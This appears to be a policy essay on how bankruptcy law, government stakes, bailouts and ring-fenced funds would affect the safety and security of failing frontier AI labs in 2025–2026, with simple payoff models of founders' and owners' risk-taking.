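Governments that invest in a company can get very different amounts of control over it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for a 9.9% stake. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says* notes that the government also holds a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets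 it veto some company decisions. A stake like Intel's would keep an AI lab in business without giving officials any say over safety, while a golden share could let them block a model's release.

Officials can influence releases without the government owning a stake in the developer. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*.

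### What bankruptcy law protects

A lab that wanted to keep operating would probably file under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code. Its managers would normally stay in charge as the "debtor in possession", with most of the powers and duties of a court-appointed trustee. The court can replace them for fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement, or if a change would serve creditors and owners.

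In bankruptcy, a company's managers must preserve its value for its creditors, and for its shareholders if anything is left after the creditors are paid. That duty does not cover people whom a model might harm in the future. Anthropic's directors also have a duty to the public, but it is unsettled how much that would count against creditors' interests in bankruptcy.

In bankruptcy, managers need the court's approval for deals outside the ordinary course of business, such as selling the model weights. A company that releases a new model every few months probably wouldn't need approval for a release, because it would count as ordinary business. Lenders who fund a company through bankruptcy usually set a budget and deadlines, so they might have more influence over testing than the judge.

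Chapter 11 could also make a lab safer by freeing up money. It lets a company reject a burdensome contract and treat the supplier's loss as a debt from before the bankruptcy. In an earlier example, a lab's computing contract had become equivalent to a $30 billion debt. If the lab rejects that contract and creditors owed such debts eventually receive 20 cents on the dollar, it pays $6 billion.

Under Chapter 7, by contrast, a trustee replaces the managers. Unless the court lets the business run for a while, the security staff could lose their jobs before anyone buys the models.

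A bankrupt AI company would also be hard to price. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler asks how to value training data restricted by contract, and what happens when a company's main asset is access to someone else's model under a contract it can't transfer. Both problems could delay a sale, and somebody would have to pay for security in the meantime.

Congress has added bankruptcy protections for some people outside the usual group of creditors. If a bankrupt hospital's patients may be at risk, an ombudsman monitors their care and reports to the court. Another ombudsman advises on sales of personal data that would break a company's privacy policy. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the court appointed an ombudsman and many states objected to the sale. The winning bidder, a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, promised to honor the existing privacy policy. The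 sale of a lab's chat records might get similar scrutiny, but the Bankruptcy Code has no similar provision for dangerous model weights.

General safety law would restrain a bankrupt lab's trustee only where a specific rule exists. In *Midlantic*, a 1986 case, the trustee of a bankrupt waste-oil company abandoned two sites holding 470,000 gallons of toxic oil and stopped guarding them. The Supreme Court ruled that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. A trustee who dismissed the guards protecting a lab's model weights would be doing something similar, but the ruling would help only if a law had already identified unguarded weights as a hazard.

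California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, including measures to secure unreleased weights. A bankrupt company must still obey state law, and regulators can generally keep enforcing safety rules against it. But developers write their own frameworks and can revise them, so a developer short of cash could weaken its promises as long as it published the change and its reasons. Federal officials can block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but that power doesn't cover a sale to a careless American buyer.

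When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt releases. That agreement might not bind a company that bought only OpenAI's models.

### The dispute over rescuing AI companies

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, then retreated after a public outcry, as described in the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. Weeks later he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "a reversal would risk recession". His argument against a bailout depends on labs failing one at a time. If several failed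 together, the risk of recession could justify a rescue.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, opposes any bailout. In its report, the institute says governments usually justify rescues by claiming that the companies are too important to lose, or that they are sound and suffered a shock they didn't cause. It rejects the first claim, arguing that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy and wouldn't spread losses the way banks do. It also argues that rescues encourage the risk-taking that causes the next crisis.

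That is a case against saving investors, which costs far more than keeping a failed lab's models secure. In the earlier made-up example, 500 safety and security staff cost $500 million a year. A government could pay them and still let the shareholders lose everything.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, want the government to take over failed labs instead. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes splitting each lab in two. Its research would go to public institutions modeled on the national laboratories, and its computing would be run like a water or electricity utility. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and staff would be paid like civil servants. The public labs would aim for useful AI rather than artificial general intelligence and weigh the cost of each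 large training run against its benefit to the public.

Public ownership would remove the commercial pressure to release early, but other pressures could replace it. One reader of the essay warned that the current administration would use public labs for authoritarian control. Anthropic has refused to drop its limits on weapons and surveillance, but a government that owned the company could lift them. Lower pay could also drive away security experts if Google or Meta were still hiring, though that risk would be smaller if every lab were in trouble.

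Critics on both the left and the right oppose a bailout. On 20 November 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog, asked Democrats to rule out public money "under any circumstance", in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*. The conservative columnist Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, compares the support for AI to the bank rescues of 2008. Senator Bernie Sanders wants "Big Tech oligarchs" to pay for any rescue, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026).

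Some critics think a covert bailout has already begun. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer borrow the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules. They count a Senate-approved bill that would speed up data center construction as covert. They also object to the White House's 12 November call for agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Scherer also wrote the Open Markets report, so the two works are not independent.

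The administration has not been consistent about liability. Two months earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress not to exempt labs from it, arguing that liability was the best guarantee of safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. The difference between those positions matters little to a lab that already couldn't pay for the harm it might cause.

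The latest official statements on a financial rescue are mixed. In October, Treasury Secretary Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). In November, President Trump said of taking a stake in Nvidia, "maybe I should do it" (Mint, 2026, *‘Maybe I should do it’*). The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* reports that he had not raised the idea with the company and that it was unclear how a deal would work. Nvidia is very profitable, so buying its shares would be weak evidence that the government would save an insolvent lab.

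By then, the government owned stakes in 41 private businesses, and critics worried about conflicts of interest, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). A government with shares in a lab would profit from releases that its officials might need to stop. Mint also relays a July report that Sam Altman had discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI. With that stake, taxpayers would lose money if OpenAI failed, which would give officials another reason to rescue it.

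### Expecting a rescue

Suppose a lab's owners can choose between a cautious plan and an aggressive one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of leaving them with $100 billion, and the aggressive plan has a 70% chance of leaving them with $120 billion. If they get nothing when a plan fails, the cautious plan is worth $90 billion on average and the aggressive one $84 billion, so they choose the cautious plan.

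Now suppose the government rescues failing labs with probability r and lets the owners keep $40 billion. In billions of dollars, the cautious plan is worth 90 + 4r and the aggressive one 84 + 12r, so the owners prefer the aggressive plan if r is above 75%. If r is 80%, the lab's chance of closing drops from 10% without rescues to 6%, because the government saves it in most cases. But the switch to the aggressive plan triples its chance of getting into trouble, from 10% to 30%, and makes it more likely to go through a desperate period in which it might cut its testing.

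If a rescue left a lab's owners with nothing, as Schneier and Sanders propose, the owners would no longer be tempted to take risks in the expectation of being rescued. Lenders would still be tempted if the government repaid them in full, because they could fund an aggressive lab without checking what it was doing.

### Expecting to lose control

Founders may care more about running their company than about money. Suppose keeping control is worth 100 points to a founder whose lab is almost out of cash. Caution gives a 10% chance of keeping control, and rushing out a model gives 30%. Rushing also brings an expected loss of 10 points from a possible disaster and the resulting disgrace. If a founder who loses the lab still has something worth k points, perhaps a job under the new owner, caution is worth 10 + 0.9k points and rushing is worth 20 + 0.7k, so the founder rushes if k is less than 50.

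A comfortable exit would therefore prevent some last gambles, but it would also give the founder less reason to be careful earlier. Suppose that signing another long computing contract while the lab was still rich would have raised the founder's chance of losing control by ten percentage points. That would have lowered the founder's expected payoff by ten points if failure left nothing (k = 0), but by only five if k was 50.

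One way to discourage founders from delaying bankruptcy would be to let them keep a role if they sought protection with six months of cash left, but not if they waited until the money was gone. They might still wait if they believed the next model would save the company.

### When several labs fail together

In the five-lab example, each lab has a 10% chance of failing in normal times and a 50% chance in a bust. If one lab fails, the chance that at most one of its four rivals is healthy is about 0.4% in normal times and 31% in a bust. Even a healthy rival might lack the cash to buy another lab during a bust.

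Larger companies could rescue or buy a failing lab, but the same crash would weaken them. On 25 November 2026 Alphabet's shares were about 35% below their midyear level and Broadcom's were 41% below their high for the year, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). To buy a lab with shares at that price, Alphabet would have to issue about 54% more of them than at midyear. Nvidia might have to pay out on guarantees, for which Horowitz cites a maximum of $118 billion in its latest accounts. Alphabet could still have afforded to buy a failed lab that autumn, but its shareholders might have objected.

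With fewer private buyers, the government would be under more pressure to act. The economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer call the banking version of this problem "too many to fail". When one bank fails, healthy banks can buy it, but when many fail, the government may find it cheaper to rescue them than to close them all. Banks that know this have a reason to take the same risks as their rivals, because a rescue is more likely if they fail together.

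Labs could respond in the same way, for example by relying on the same suppliers and making the same bet on future demand. An expected rescue would then raise ρ, the correlation in the Vasicek model, and therefore the chance that labs fail together.

A bust would also make it harder to block a dangerous merger. American competition authorities may let a dominant company buy a rival if the rival would otherwise fail and no other available buyer would harm competition less. If Google were the only company able to buy Anthropic, the authorities would be more likely to approve the purchase. The merger might keep Anthropic's models secure but leave fewer independent labs.

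### Paying for safety after the money runs out

Ring-fenced funds would set aside money for safety while a lab is still rich. American nuclear plant owners already have to set aside money to dismantle their reactors, usually in a separate trust. A lab's fund might hold $750 million, enough to pay the 500 safety and security people in the earlier example for 18 months. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each lab in the White House's voluntary accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. The fund could also cover the auditor's fees, which a lab that can't pay its suppliers may otherwise stop paying.

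A lab would have to create the fund early, because creditors can challenge some transfers that an insolvent company made in the two years before bankruptcy. Even a fund protected from creditors couldn't stop managers from releasing a model unless its trustees could block releases.

Insurance or a bond would bring in an outside company that pays if the lab can't. The Texas rule for oil producers suggests this can make small companies more careful. But companies that issue bonds often demand more collateral when a customer's finances weaken. A lab could then lose cash when it needed it most, so the requirement might push it into default. Regulators could reduce that danger by requiring the full collateral at the start, but the lab would then have less to spend on everything else.

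A lab's advance plan for winding down would resemble the "living wills" that American law requires from the largest banks. It could list every copy of the lab's weights, the staff needed to guard them, the models to withdraw first and the companies qualified to take over. A plan written in good times may name buyers that are also failing when the lab needs them. It might also call for deleting a dangerous model, and creditors would fight that in court because the model could be the lab's most valuable asset.

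Britain goes further for energy suppliers. When Bulb collapsed in 2021, its special administrators had to put continued supply to customers ahead of creditors' interests. A similar law for labs could make security the administrator's first duty and allow a halt to releases. Lenders would charge more if they knew their interests would come second, and somebody would have to fund the administration, as the British government did for Bulb. Higher borrowing costs would fall mostly on labs without a rich parent company, which are also the most likely to need an administrator.
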